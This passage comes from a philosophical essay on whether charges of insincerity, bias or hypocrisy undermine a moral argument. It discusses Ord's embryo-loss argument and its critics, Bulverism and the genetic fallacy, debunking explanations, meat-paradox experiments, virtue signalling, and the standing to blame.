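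People tell opponents of the death penalty that they would change their minds if someone murdered their child. Perhaps they would, but Anderson and colleagues think victims tend to exaggerate the harm done to them and are badly placed to decide on a proportionate punishment. By contrast, they think a Tennessee Titans fan who denies that his team plays dirty would change his mind if he weren't a fan, and would be right to. They cite a 1954 study in which Hastorf and Cantril polled Dartmouth and Princeton supporters after a football game and found that each group interpreted the game in its own team's favour. They also say that politicians who want severe penalties for minor offences at school would soften if they knew what the pupils' lives were like, and would be right to.

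Lumer objects that emotional involvement disqualifies the grieving parent from judging, while the politician can't judge properly without empathy. He thinks a considered moral judgement requires knowing how everyone is affected, which nobody learns from a single position, and then weighing it all calmly. He also argues that we can't tell which position produces more correct answers unless we already know them. The speaker can also deny that she would change her mind, and she presumably knows her mind better than her critic does. Lumer would treat the challenge as an invitation to reconsider a hasty judgement.

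His point about correct answers goes too far in the football case. The two sets of supporters disagreed about the same game, so we don't need to know who committed the fouls to see that loyalty is a poor guide. His point is more convincing about the death penalty, where people disagree about whether a parent's anger distorts the truth or reveals it. Anna may well agree that she would buy the cheap chicken on a cleaner's wages. That would suggest that poverty makes her principle harder to keep, and perhaps excuses people who break it, but she isn't poor.

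### Miscarriage and the status of embryos

Philosophers have argued at length about one challenge of this kind. Many opponents of abortion hold that a human embryo is a person from conception, with the same moral status as an adult. Ord (2008), in *The scourge*, argues that this claim has an unwelcome consequence:

1. Embryos have the same moral status as adults from the moment of conception.
2. A very large proportion of embryos die naturally.
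3. So natural embryo loss is one of the greatest problems of our time, and we must do almost everything in our power to prevent it.

Hershenov (2020), in *Do Pro-Lifers Believe What They Claim to Believe?*, reports Ord's figure of about 220 million natural embryo deaths each year, compared with 56 million deaths after birth. On these figures, counting the embryos lowers average life expectancy in the developed world from 78 to 29, and preventing one in twenty of the embryo deaths would save more lives than are lost to cancer.

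In 2017 the philosopher Amy Berg argued that people who believe in personhood from conception must either "radically change their political and medical priorities" or accept that they don't really treat fetuses as persons from that moment. She pointed out that nobody gives up on fighting AIDS or cancer. AIDS went from mysterious to relatively manageable within a couple of decades.

The size of the loss is uncertain because most of these embryos die before anyone knows about the pregnancy. Simkulet (2021), in *The Moral Significance of Abortion Inconsistency Arguments*, puts it at more than 60 per cent of pregnancies, citing works from 1977 and 1990, while Berg gives a range of 22 to 89 per cent. With about 130 million births a year, a loss of 22 per cent would mean roughly 37 million embryos. That is fewer than the number of people who die after birth each year, but several times the number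 who die of cancer. Ord's argument therefore works even with the lowest estimate, although his most striking comparisons do not.

Ord and Berg each go on to suggest that opponents of abortion may not believe what they say about embryos. Ord's three steps don't depend on this challenge to their sincerity. The steps would be just as strong if every opponent of abortion raised money for research into miscarriage.

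### Other beliefs and other ways of acting

Colgrove, Blackshaw and Rodger (2020), in *Prolife Hypocrisy*, answer a family of these challenges, including the complaint that opponents of abortion should adopt more of the frozen embryos left over from fertility treatment. They find the same pattern in each. The critic says what consistent opponents of abortion would do or believe, observes that actual opponents don't, and concludes that they are inconsistent.

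Blackshaw, Colgrove and Rodger first object that opponents of abortion are a diverse group. Joshua Shaw, who defends the inconsistency challenges, replies that academic critics usually address only those who think embryos have full moral status. In *Why inconsistency arguments fail* (2022), the three agree that many critics do, but they quote the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's sweeping remark that "nobody consistently regards the fertilized ovum as a full-fledged person". They also cite Don Marquis's argument that abortion is wrong because it deprives the fetus of a future like ours. Someone who agrees with Marquis doesn't need to accept Ord's first step.

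Opponents may also have other beliefs that explain their priorities. Many think killing is much worse than letting die, and conclude that they should fight abortion first. According to the anti-abortion group Secular Pro-Life (2013), Ord answers that if full moral status gave us no duty to save embryos from natural death, we would have no duty to save a drowning child either. The group replies that however many embryos people ought to save, it doesn't follow that anyone may kill one. Both points can hold, because Ord gives a good reason to think that people who accept his first step have some duty to prevent miscarriages, but neglecting that duty wouldn't make abortion permissible.

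Opponents of abortion may also think that little can be done about miscarriage. In *Inconsistency arguments still do not matter*, Blackshaw, Colgrove and Rodger (2021) argue that miscarriage has many causes, that doctors can't currently prevent the leading one, chromosomal abnormality, and that induced abortion is the leading preventable cause of death. Simkulet replies that one remedy may work against many causes, as aspirin does for many kinds of pain. He also thinks it opportunistic to count only what current technology can prevent, since the critics are asking for research. Ord cites estimates that chromosomal defects cause 30 to 60 per cent of miscarriages. Based on his total, roughly 90 to 150 million miscarriages a year have other causes.

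In *Where's the evidence for prolife hypocrisy?*, Blackshaw and colleagues say that even if opponents are mistaken about this, acting on a mistaken belief is not inconsistent: "being wrong isn't being hypocritical". They allow that this applies even to bizarre beliefs. Someone who thought that frozen embryos were in constant agony could consistently call them persons and let clinics destroy them.

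That is correct, but it makes consistency very easy to achieve. The critic still learns which further belief the position depends on, and can ask whether it is true. As Blackshaw and colleagues say, this changes the subject, but the new question is much more useful than whether opponents of abortion are hypocrites.

Blackshaw and colleagues' remaining defence is that people can act on the same belief in different ways. Simkulet mocks this with a story about Jack, who is in a room with a starving child and has a spare sandwich. Instead of giving the child the sandwich, Jack posts pictures online to raise awareness, and the child dies. Blackshaw and colleagues instead put Jack in a room with 100 children, some starving, some ill and some in danger of being killed. He can save only one, and he does. Simkulet answers that this assumes Jack is doing all he can. In Simkulet's version, there are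 300 children in the room, but Jack says he can see only 100 of them.

Neither side has gone far towards answering the factual question of which Jack opponents of abortion most resemble. Blackshaw and colleagues mention the Catholic Church's hunger relief and say that almost everyone who adopts frozen embryos opposes abortion. They suggest comparing opponents' generosity with other people's. Simkulet points to Rob Lovering's evidence that such help for embryos is rare. But we could learn very little about anyone's attitude to miscarriage from figures for hunger relief.

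### Do more or drop the opposition

Colgrove and colleagues also say that a successful charge of hypocrisy would criticise opponents of abortion without threatening their beliefs. Simkulet agrees that such a charge wouldn't refute anyone, but denies that he is making one. In *The inconsistency argument*, he argues that opponents must either do more to prevent the deaths of embryos or stop opposing abortion, and he attributes their inaction to "resolvable confusion". Colgrove and colleagues object that critics who succeed may only encourage millions of people to make the world much worse by the critics' own standards. Simkulet answers that the world would become much better by the opponents' standards, so the argument matters either way.

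Simkulet compares his method to that of Socrates, and says that anyone with contradictory beliefs has at least one false belief. That is true, but a woman who thinks she ought to support research into miscarriage and never gets round to it doesn't have contradictory beliefs. To show that she does, he has to show that things she accepts contradict each other.

Simkulet also charges that his opponents' defences would protect any position, because everyone has other beliefs and could do other things. He imagines Jacqueline, who becomes convinced during her own pregnancy that embryos are persons and campaigns tirelessly for them. Her doctor advises her to rest until the birth. She decides instead to have an abortion and keep campaigning, since hers is only one embryo and the campaign might do more good overall. Simkulet argues that if opponents of abortion can defend themselves by citing the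 other good they do, so can Jacqueline.

This works against anyone who thinks that another good deed is always enough. But Blackshaw and colleagues say in their reply to Shaw that an alternative must fulfil the obligation in question. Someone who thinks Jacqueline has a duty not to end her own embryo's life can say that no amount of campaigning fulfils it. By contrast, people can fulfil a duty to help prevent deaths in many ways.

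Simkulet argues that people who oppose legal abortion are already committed to a demanding duty to help. He relies on Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a person who wakes up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use that person's kidneys for nine months. Thomson argues that the violinist's right to life doesn't give him a right to use someone else's body. Simkulet concludes that people who want to ban abortion must believe that a fetus has a right to assistance. He adds that doctors could perform abortions by cutting the umbilical cord and letting the fetus die, so the difference between killing and letting die can't justify a ban on all abortions.

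Blackshaw and colleagues reply that they know of no opponent of abortion who thinks people have a right to be given whatever they need to survive. Following the philosopher Hendricks, they say that a fetus may have a right to use its mother's body even if there is no such general right. If so, a woman could owe her fetus nine months of support even if strangers didn't owe it medical research. Opponents who accept this argument escape the dilemma, but they have to explain why a woman owes so much to a fetus, particularly if she didn't choose to become pregnant.

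Shaw's version concludes instead that people's opposition to abortion doesn't come from a belief that embryos are persons. If it did, they would also fight miscarriage, and they don't. The argument is valid, but its first premise is open to the objection that weakness of will, distraction and other factors can keep people from acting on a sincere belief. Blackshaw and colleagues suggest a more modest form, which concludes only that people who hold the belief and don't do what it requires are inconsistent. Shaw and his critics agree that one has to judge these arguments case by case.

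### Why Huemer and Caplan disagree about it

Huemer himself raised miscarriage in 2021 as another example of a useless attack on sincerity. He had heard people say that the neglect of miscarriage proves opponents of abortion are lying. Huemer is agnostic about whether and when fetuses have rights, and he wrote that this argument didn't move him "one inch" towards the pro-choice position. Caplan replied that the argument was "overstated, but still seems probative". If people really think embryos are human, he asked, why aren't they interested in saving them from accidental death?

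People who say embryos are persons but do little about miscarriage may still be sincere. They may think that killing is worse than letting die, that research into preventing miscarriage would fail, or that a woman has special duties to her own fetus. Many have probably never heard how common miscarriage is. Their inaction is some evidence that they don't believe embryos are persons, as Caplan says, but it is weak evidence, and it is even weaker evidence about whether embryos are persons. Huemer is right to ignore it when he tries to work out whether abortion is wrong.

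Ord's three steps are different because they don't mention activists. Someone as undecided as Huemer could ask himself whether he can believe that natural embryo loss is a far greater disaster than cancer. If he can't, he has a reason to doubt that embryos have full moral status. That reason may not be strong, since most people formed their attitude to early miscarriage without much thought. Adelstein made the same objection to relying on the feeling that houses are harmless.

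Caplan himself makes a direct argument of this kind, which Crone quotes and disputes in *Abortion and Adoption*. Caplan asks whether you should save one baby or a dozen human embryos from a fire if you can't save both. Almost everyone says the baby, and he concludes that an embryo has far less moral worth than a baby.

Hershenov thinks such examples mix up moral worth with the chances of a successful rescue. A frozen embryo may not survive thawing, and if it does, a woman must be willing to carry it. He therefore changes the example so that the baby is also frozen, may not survive thawing, and will need to share a volunteer's kidneys for nine months. He finds it much less obvious that one should save this baby first. Whether or not he is right, his disagreement with Caplan is now about embryos rather than anyone's sincerity.

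### The version that survives

Hershenov also gives the best reply to the charge about miscarriage. Many ways of preventing miscarriages would work by changing which sperm meets which egg, or by delaying conception. A different, healthy embryo would then exist in place of the one that would have died, so nobody would have been rescued. Treatment would also burden women, many of whom don't want to be pregnant. But he concedes that these reasons probably don't explain why so many opponents of abortion have shown little interest in miscarriage, since most have never considered them. He suspects that people find it hard to care about a death so early that often nobody knew about the pregnancy.

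He then supposes that all miscarriages happened at the end of the ninth month, and expects that opponents of abortion would demand a huge increase in research. Since they don't think a fetus gains moral status as pregnancy progresses, he concludes that they should demand some increase now. He accepts part of Ord's conclusion without accepting that his side is insincere.

According to Symons in *Is spontaneous abortion a problem for pro-life advocates?*, Blackshaw and Rodger went further in an earlier article. They wrote that opponents of abortion should strongly encourage research into miscarriage, and that failing to do so "may indicate" that critics are right about what these opponents believe. This is surprising because Blackshaw and Rodger later argued that such challenges don't matter.

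The version of this argument that still works compares two of the opponent's judgements, instead of comparing a judgement with a habit. A critic can ask an opponent of abortion what she thinks we should do if newborns were dying at the rate that embryos do, and why we should do less for embryos. He would need to show that she believes in full moral status from conception, that she would consider research a duty if the victims were newborns, and that research has a real prospect of saving embryos that already exist. He would also need to show that differences such as the burden on women don't justify treating the two cases as differently as she does. If he showed all this, she would have to support more research or accept that early embryos matter less than newborns.

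She could make either choice and still oppose abortion. Most miscarriages happen earlier in pregnancy than most abortions, so she could decide that full moral status begins some weeks after conception and still oppose most of the abortions she opposed before.

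## Explaining an opponent's view by motive or bias

When Ben says that Anna objects to factory farms only because her boyfriend is vegan, he proposes a cause for her belief and hints that, given this cause, no one needs to take the belief seriously.

### Bulverism

The writer C. S. Lewis called this kind of reply *Bulverism* in an essay that the website Lewisiana dates to 1941. He named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. As a boy, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father says so only because he is a man.

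In a passage quoted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis complains that people now assume without discussion that a man is wrong, and distract attention from this by explaining "how he became so silly". He thinks they should show that the man is wrong before looking for psychological causes. He gives the example of someone who has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money in the bank. A friend who suspects that this is wishful thinking can find out only by working through the sum.

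According to a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis held that all beliefs have causes and that a reason is a special kind of cause. The Bulverist claims to have reasons for his own view but treats his opponent's as merely caused. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives an example of a cause that is also a reason. He believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and this memory both explains and supports his belief.

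Ben doesn't say which sort of cause he has in mind when he mentions the boyfriend. The boyfriend may have shown Anna a film of a chicken farm, or she may have wanted him to like her.

Lewis's rule works better for sums than for ethics. Anyone can check a sum without considering the accountant's state of mind. A moral argument usually reaches a point where something just seems wrong, or doesn't, and if a bias produced that impression, rechecking the argument will produce it again. Caplan can follow every line of Huemer's case against factory farms and still find it obvious that a cow's pain hardly matters. If he wonders whether to trust that impression, it makes sense to ask where it came from.

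### The genetic fallacy

The *genetic fallacy* is philosophers' name for inferring that a belief is true or false from how it arose. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, traces the term to a 1934 book by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, but the inference is much older. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes observed that people imagine gods with human bodies and clothes, and said that horses and cattle, if they could draw, would draw their gods as horses and cattle. His remark is damaging to Greek religion, but the gods might still look like people even if the Greeks believed they did only out of vanity.

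There are odd exceptions. If an all-knowing being who always lies tells someone that it will rain, it won't. Ordinary causes of belief aren't so neatly connected to the truth.

In a 1938 book, Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between how someone arrives at a theory and whether the theory is justified. Srinivasan mentions that Reichenbach seems to have had in mind the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his own, for their "Jewish origin". He wrote the book in Istanbul, where he had fled in 1933 after losing his post in Berlin.

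So Ben cannot show that Anna's claim is false by pointing to the boyfriend. He might still use the boyfriend to argue for the weaker conclusion that Anna has no good grounds for believing the claim.

### When a cause gives reason for doubt

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of their meaning ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic sentences, which are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

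In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses Cohen's case to ask when such discoveries should change anyone's mind. She calls a factor an irrelevant influence if it has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Everyone's beliefs have such influences, so having one can't be enough to discredit a belief. Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could consider it lucky that his upbringing had inclined him towards it. Vavova replies that if she learned that someone had hypnotised her into thinking that Portland is the capital of Maine, she ought to doubt it, and that it would be absurd to consider herself lucky that the hypnotist knew geography.

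In her main example, you watch a short video as part of an experiment and then read data about pet therapy for elderly patients. The data convince you, and you go home with a puppy for your grandmother. Then the experimenters write to say that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to read the data in a particular way, and that all the primed participants did so. They won't tell you which half you were in.

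The effect on your confidence depends on how accurately unprimed readers judge the data. Suppose 200 experiments of this kind test different treatments, half of which work, and we take one participant from each. That gives 100 people who read about a treatment that works and 100 who read about one that doesn't, and half of each group is primed. Unprimed readers judge the data correctly nine times in ten, while primed readers always conclude that the treatment works. In the first group, 45 unprimed and 50 primed readers will believe in the treatment. In the second, 5 unprimed and 50 primed readers will. So 95 of the 150 believers are right, or about 63 per cent. Without priming, 90 per cent of believers would be right. If you found out that you had been primed, the chance that the treatment works would be 50 per cent, the same as before you read anything.

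Those who were primed would have believed in the treatment whether or not it worked. Their belief has a likelihood ratio of one, so it is no evidence that the treatment works. A debunking explanation is meant to show that someone's opinion is likewise no evidence, or almost none, for what they believe.

This test needs careful wording for moral beliefs. If it is wrong to torture people for fun, it presumably couldn't have been right, so it makes little sense to ask what Anna would have thought if it were. Srinivasan avoids this problem by asking whether we have independent reason to think that the process behind the belief tends to produce true beliefs on the subject. We could ask whether Anna would have reached the same opinion if the film had shown contented chickens in a meadow. If she would have agreed with her boyfriend anyway, her agreement is no evidence about farms.

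A successful explanation of this kind removes support for a view but gives no evidence against it. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* makes this precise by treating a person's judgement like a reading from an instrument. If you start with confidence *p*, and the instrument is right with probability *r*, then after it reads "true" your confidence should be *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)). When *r* is one half, the reading is no better than chance and your confidence should stay at *p*. If Anna already thought it 80 per cent likely that factory farming was wrong before she met her boyfriend, and his influence was worthless as evidence, she should go back to 80 per cent rather than adopt Ben's opinion.

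*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* also argues that the instrument model has trouble with doubts about one's own reasoning. A pilot reads her gauges, works out that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles, and then hears from ground control that lack of oxygen has probably impaired her thinking. Most people would say she should stop being confident. But before take-off she would have said that the state of her brain has no bearing on whether those gauge readings mean enough fuel, and by the standard rules of probability she should then ignore the warning. The paper finds no way to fit her case to the model as long as she is uncertain about what it is rational to conclude. It also lists White and Srinivasan among the philosophers who argue against the view that she should stop being confident.

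### How much Ben has to show

Vavova's own principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means setting aside the belief and the arguments for it. They can't reassure themselves about the priming by saying that pet therapy works and that they were lucky to end up believing it.

White was suspicious of a stricter principle, under which people must give up a belief unless they have independent reason to think themselves reliable. Nobody could meet that standard for all her beliefs at once, because nobody can show that she isn't a brain in a vat without relying on any of them. Vavova agrees that the principle is too demanding. Hers requires actual evidence of error, which Ben has to supply. The mere possibility that Anna wanted to please her boyfriend is no more worrying than the possibility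 that someone once primed the experimenter.

Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, takes a middle position on "gray cases", in which learning what caused a belief makes someone uneasy without justifying her in giving it up. He thinks she then has a reason to do something about the unease, one that makes it commendable but not obligatory to look into the matter. This position would suit Anna, who could keep her view for now and read something about poultry farming that her boyfriend didn't recommend.

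### A cause that applies to both sides

Ben grew up with roast chicken every Sunday, and all his friends eat meat. If the influence of the people around us discredits our moral opinions, it discredits his too.

A debunking explanation that applies equally to the critic can still give both sides a reason for doubt. Writers often say that such an explanation fails, which is true if the critic wants to win the argument. Cohen's discovery applied just as well to Harvard. He thought the two schools were equally good, and since they disagreed, one group had to be wrong. Vavova concludes that Cohen should have become less confident, and by the same reasoning so should his counterparts at Harvard.

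White thinks a case like this worries us only because it involves disagreement. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, the opinion would still be suspect even though nobody disagreed.

To favor his own view over Anna's, Ben needs a difference between their situations that he can establish without assuming he is right about chickens. Vavova imagines such a difference for Cohen. Harvard had W. V. Quine, who rejected the distinction, and Oxford had A. J. Ayer. If Quine had been charismatic and Ayer dull, Cohen could reasonably have thought that the Harvard students were more likely to have been swayed by their teacher's personality. Similarly, Ben would have a point if Anna had adopted the political opinions of each of her last three boyfriends and dropped them after the break-up.

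Srinivasan doubts that critics can often find such neutral ground. She imagines a critic who dismisses her feminism as a product of left-wing teaching and points out that she would have thought differently with different teachers. She replies that she has reflected on women's experiences, including her own, with the help of feminist theory, and doesn't simply believe what she was taught. The critic objects that only a feminist would call this a superior method. But when he describes her method as believing whatever her education supplied, he already assumes that she doesn't know what she claims to know. People who disagree about whether someone's method worked have no agreed way to say what the method was.

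She adds that such critics tend to refute themselves. They need a general principle about knowledge, for instance that a belief isn't knowledge if the method behind it could easily have produced a false belief. But philosophers are much more likely to accept that principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years, so the critics' argument also applies to their own belief in the principle.

Srinivasan still thinks the critic has achieved something, because he has made her see that she must regard herself as lucky in her history. This is sometimes easy to accept, as with William Paley, who believed that God had designed plants and animals and died before Charles Darwin was born. People who know about evolution were luckier than Paley, and he would presumably have agreed with them if he had seen the evidence. Srinivasan has no such confidence that she could persuade a sincere Catholic theologian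 about homosexuality, and can say only that she is right and so must be the lucky one.

A person's background can also be an advantage. Brinkerhoff, in *Not So Irrelevant*, argues that social identity may be evidence of both error and accuracy, and that we have to weigh the two. A man who grew up on a poultry farm has a financial reason to think well of it, but he knows far more than Ben does about how chickens behave.

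The dispute between Ben and Anna falls between these examples. It is partly like Paley's case, because Ben could watch the film. If he watched it and felt nothing, their case would be more like that of Srinivasan and the theologian.

### Huemer's explanations by bias

Huemer told Caplan that debating an opponent's psychology virtually never helps, but in the same post he explains two widespread opinions psychologically. Most people think governments have a right to rule, and Huemer attributes much of this to biases he describes in a chapter of his book *The Problem of Political Authority*. He says some of the same biases affect what people think about animals, and he lists a preference for the status quo, a tendency to follow other people, self-interest, and cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of having beliefs and conduct that conflict). He writes that only "clever intellectuals" end up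 saying that cruelty to animals is fine, because they see that they must say so to justify what they already do.

Caplan noticed the first of these, and praised the chapter on authority in his rejoinder. It does look inconsistent.

Huemer's best defence begins with his use of the word "start". He wrote that the way to philosophical truth does not "start" with an opponent's sincerity or psychology. In the case of government, he first examines the theories that are supposed to explain its special status, finds them "pretty terrible", and only then asks why people believe in it. Lewis recommended this order. Huemer is also discounting a kind of judgement that nearly everyone makes, which is different from accusing one person of not meaning what he says, because people with a bias in favour of the status quo are sincere.

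Huemer can also point to cases in which everyone should accept this sort of correction. Many people feel that foreign imports are harmful. Huemer thinks they shouldn't conclude that the economic theory of trade is false, since people are biased against foreigners and the general principles of economics are relatively free of that bias. The example suits Caplan, an economist whose book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* attributes popular mistakes about economics partly to anti-foreign bias. Huemer thinks it equally plausible that people are biased against other species and that general ethical principles can correct for that bias.

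The defence works for political authority. Caplan agrees with Huemer's conclusion about authority and admires the psychology, so he can't object to the method in general.

The appeal to bias works less well for animals. Huemer first offered direct arguments. In one, he imagined two people with headaches and a single aspirin, and asked whether it should go to the one with the higher IQ because his pain must be worse. But Caplan's theory already made an exception for differences among people, which he found intuitive, though it looked ad hoc to Huemer. Huemer's arguments had not shown that Caplan was wrong, so the appeal to bias had to help show that there was an error, rather than merely explain one already exposed.

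Lewis would not have allowed this, but Vavova's principle does, provided there is independent evidence of bias. The self-interest in Huemer's list also applies more strongly to meat-eaters than to vegans. A meat-eater who came to agree with Huemer would have to change his diet for life. A vegan has a motive too, since he would not like to think he had given up animal products for nothing, but Huemer says that only the transition was hard and that staying vegan has been easy. If so, Huemer would lose less by changing his mind than Caplan would.

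The remark about clever intellectuals is harder to defend, and by Huemer's own standard he should have left it out. He made it in reply to one such intellectual, who had just said something close to the view in question. The remark attributes a purpose to a small group, and his only evidence is that most people recoil from cruelty and that the group's arguments are bad. It is the same kind of claim as Caplan's suggestion that vegetarians sense, on some level, that their premises are shaky.

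Caplan had another explanation for the bad arguments. He thought the unimportance of animal welfare "so obvious to almost everyone that asking them for arguments confuses them". Huemer replied that nothing could count against a view defended in this way, since even terrible arguments for it would be taken as proof of how obvious it was. He added, rightly, that a slaveholder could have said the same. But people also argue badly for things that are obviously true. Most of us would struggle if a stranger asked us to prove that other people have minds. So we can't tell from bad arguments whether meat-eaters are rationalising or merely confused by the question. An experiment might show which it is, if it changed people's motives and nothing else.

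### Eating beef and thinking about cows

Psychologists have run several experiments of this kind on the *meat paradox*, the problem that most people care about animals and also eat them. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, asked people to eat either dried beef or dried nuts (beef jerky and cashews, according to Bratanova 2011). The participants then reported how much moral concern they felt for animals and judged a cow's moral status and mental states.

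Loughnan and colleagues report that those who had eaten the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also made people see the cow as less capable of the mental states needed for suffering, but only indirectly, through its effect on another judgement. The evidence for this indirect effect is weaker because it depends on a correlation between two sets of ratings, and the experimenters controlled only which snack people ate.

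Bastian and colleagues carried out three further studies in *Don't mind meat?* (2012). In the first, people attributed less of a mind to animals that they considered suitable to eat. This could be rationalisation, but people could also be sensibly choosing to eat the animals with the least mental life. In the second, meat-eaters who were reminded of the link between meat and animal suffering played down the minds of food animals. In the third, people who expected to eat meat very soon attributed less of a mind to an animal, and doing so reduced their unpleasant feelings.

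A 2024 registered report, *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with high statistical power and found support for the original hypotheses. In a registered report, a journal reviews the researchers' plan before they collect data, so they can't quietly change the hypothesis to fit the results. The replication did not include the third study, the most direct test of the idea that people deny animal minds to feel better.

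The beef experiment closely resembles Vavova's story about the puppy. Chewing dried beef doesn't teach people anything about how much a cow matters, so if it changes their answers, something other than the facts about cows is affecting what they say. Ben, who has eaten meat all his life, therefore has an independent reason to be less confident when he says that chickens don't feel much. Anna's claim about him would have better evidence than his claim about her boyfriend.

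The results don't show how much less confident he should be. A laboratory experiment with one snack can't measure the effect of 30 years of Sunday roasts. That effect might be far larger, or the roasts might have settled his opinion so firmly that snacks no longer affect it. The results are also averages, and some participants may not have changed their answers at all.

The experiments also don't measure how much of a mind a cow has, which would require studying cows. They compare the judgements of people who had just eaten beef with those of people who had just eaten nuts. The beef seems more likely to have distorted people's judgement than the nuts, but the people who ate nuts could still overestimate or underestimate what cattle feel. Vegans may also have a motive to exaggerate what animals feel, and experiments on meat-eaters do not test for that.

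Caplan can object that the findings about minds barely apply to him, since he already accepts that cows feel pain and denies only that this pain matters much. But eating beef also lowered the moral status people gave the cow, and that finding bears more directly on his view. It gives him some reason to wonder whether he would still have the same intuition after a year without meat.

The third study is relevant to Huemer's explanation of the bad arguments. If almost everyone found it obvious that animal welfare is unimportant, meat-eaters would have no discomfort to relieve by attributing less of a mind to cows. Their discomfort suggests that they think it matters how animals are treated, as Huemer said. But this is evidence about ordinary people who like meat and feel a bit bad about it. It doesn't show that any particular philosopher is rationalising, so it can't justify Huemer's remark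 about intellectuals.

### Virtue signalling

Ben might have suggested a simpler motive and told Anna that she was just trying to look good, which people now call *virtue signalling*. This accusation is about why she spoke, whereas the one about the boyfriend was about why she believes what she said. She might have believed it for years and with excellent reasons, and mentioned it then to impress someone.

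The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke prefer the term *moral grandstanding*, which they analysed in a 2016 article of that name and in a book, *Grandstanding* (2020). On their account, a grandstander wants other people to think she is morally impressive, and contributes to a moral discussion largely to satisfy that desire. In some typical forms they describe, people pile on, repeating a criticism others have already made, or ramp up, so that if one person calls a politician's conduct wrong, the next calls it disgraceful and a third wants him in prison. Grandstanders also find moral problems where there are none, and display more outrage than the case deserves.

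Tosi and Warmke think grandstanding is harmful because it pushes groups towards extreme positions, makes onlookers cynical about moral talk, and wears out outrage that people may need for something serious. But they advise against publicly accusing anyone of it. Whether someone is grandstanding depends on her motives, which observers can seldom see. Two people can post the same sentence, one out of vanity and the other because she is upset. The accused will deny it, and the discussion will shift from her topic to her character. The accuser may also be showing off. Tosi and Warmke recommend that people use the idea to examine what they themselves are about to say.

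They also accept that a grandstander can be sincere and can be right, so even if the accusation were true, Ben would still have to answer Anna's argument.

Neil Levy goes further in *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* (2020), arguing that people accused of virtue signalling should often admit to it without embarrassment. He thinks signalling a commitment to shared norms is one of the central functions of moral talk, since people need to know whom they can trust and which standards others will uphold. Moral talk can do this even if the speaker isn't thinking about her reputation, and a speaker who does care about her reputation can still be sincere. So Levy denies that virtue signalling is hypocritical as such.

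He also holds that these signals are evidence about morality itself. If many people condemn a practice, others have some reason to think it is wrong, just as the opinions of several competent doctors are a reason to accept a diagnosis. On this view, piling on can be useful because the tenth person to object lets everyone know that ten people object.

Motive matters more here than Levy's defence suggests. The tenth objection adds evidence only if the person who makes it has thought about the question, or would have kept quiet if she disagreed. If she joined in because nine others had and she didn't want to look callous, she would have said the same whatever she thought, so her objection adds almost no evidence. A charge of grandstanding, if there is evidence for it, can therefore weaken an appeal to numbers, just as the preacher's bonds weakened his prophecy.

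Anna didn't appeal to numbers, and saying at lunch that she objected to factory farms required no sacrifice. If she wanted Ben to think she cared about chickens, ordering the limp salad would have been much more convincing.

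## Does a hypocrite lose the right to blame?

Ben may accept that Anna means what she says, and not care why she said it, but still resent hearing it from someone who ate the chicken on Friday. People usually express this by asking, "Who are you to say so?" If Ben asks this, he is objecting to Anna blaming him, as he thinks she is, but he doesn't dispute her claim about factory farms.

Philosophers call the entitlement to blame someone *standing to blame*, and many think a person can lack it even when the other person deserves blame. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, start with Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. After each finds out about the other, Jeff reproaches Kate. She calls him a hypocrite and asks who he is to blame her. Kate isn't defending cheating, because if cheating were all right, she would have no reason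 to hold Jeff's against him.

On their definition, to blame someone is to believe that they acted wrongly and to feel something like resentment or indignation because of it. Jeff's belief that Kate acted wrongly is true, and he doesn't need permission to hold it. But he may have lost the right to be indignant with her, or to tell her so.

Anna may not have been blaming anybody. She gave an argument, but Leibowitz observes that people who do what an argument condemns naturally hear it as criticism of them. If she told Ben that she thinks no worse of him than of herself, he would have little reason to keep questioning her standing, but he would still need to answer her argument.

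### Cohen on who may condemn

The modern discussion owes a lot to the philosopher G. A. Cohen. His *Casting the First Stone* (2006) opens with Israel's ambassador to Britain, who told BBC radio in 2003 that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen asked whether the ambassador was in a position to condemn anyone for such attacks.

*A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (Patrick Todd, 2019) quotes Cohen's list of ways people try to silence a critic. They can say that they didn't do it, or that they had a justification or an excuse. They can also make none of these defences and instead deny that this critic is entitled to condemn them. One ground for denying this is that the critic has done the same thing. When Shapiro scolds Goldstein for missing a night at the club, Goldstein says "Look who's talking", because Shapiro missed two last week. Another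 ground is that the critic helped bring about the act. A Nazi commander can't condemn a subordinate for obeying his orders, though Cohen thinks everybody else can.

Cohen held that a critic who loses the capacity to condemn can still see and speak the truth. So someone may be able to state a well-grounded moral truth without being in a good position to condemn. He admitted that he did not yet know exactly what "not in a position to criticize" means.

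A later article, also called *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen's own condemnation of Israel was ungrounded and came from anger, so he had no standing to voice it. By Cohen's distinction, only the charge that it was ungrounded bears on whether he was right, since he could have been correct about the ambassador even if he was angry and lacked standing.

### What the hypocrite has done wrong

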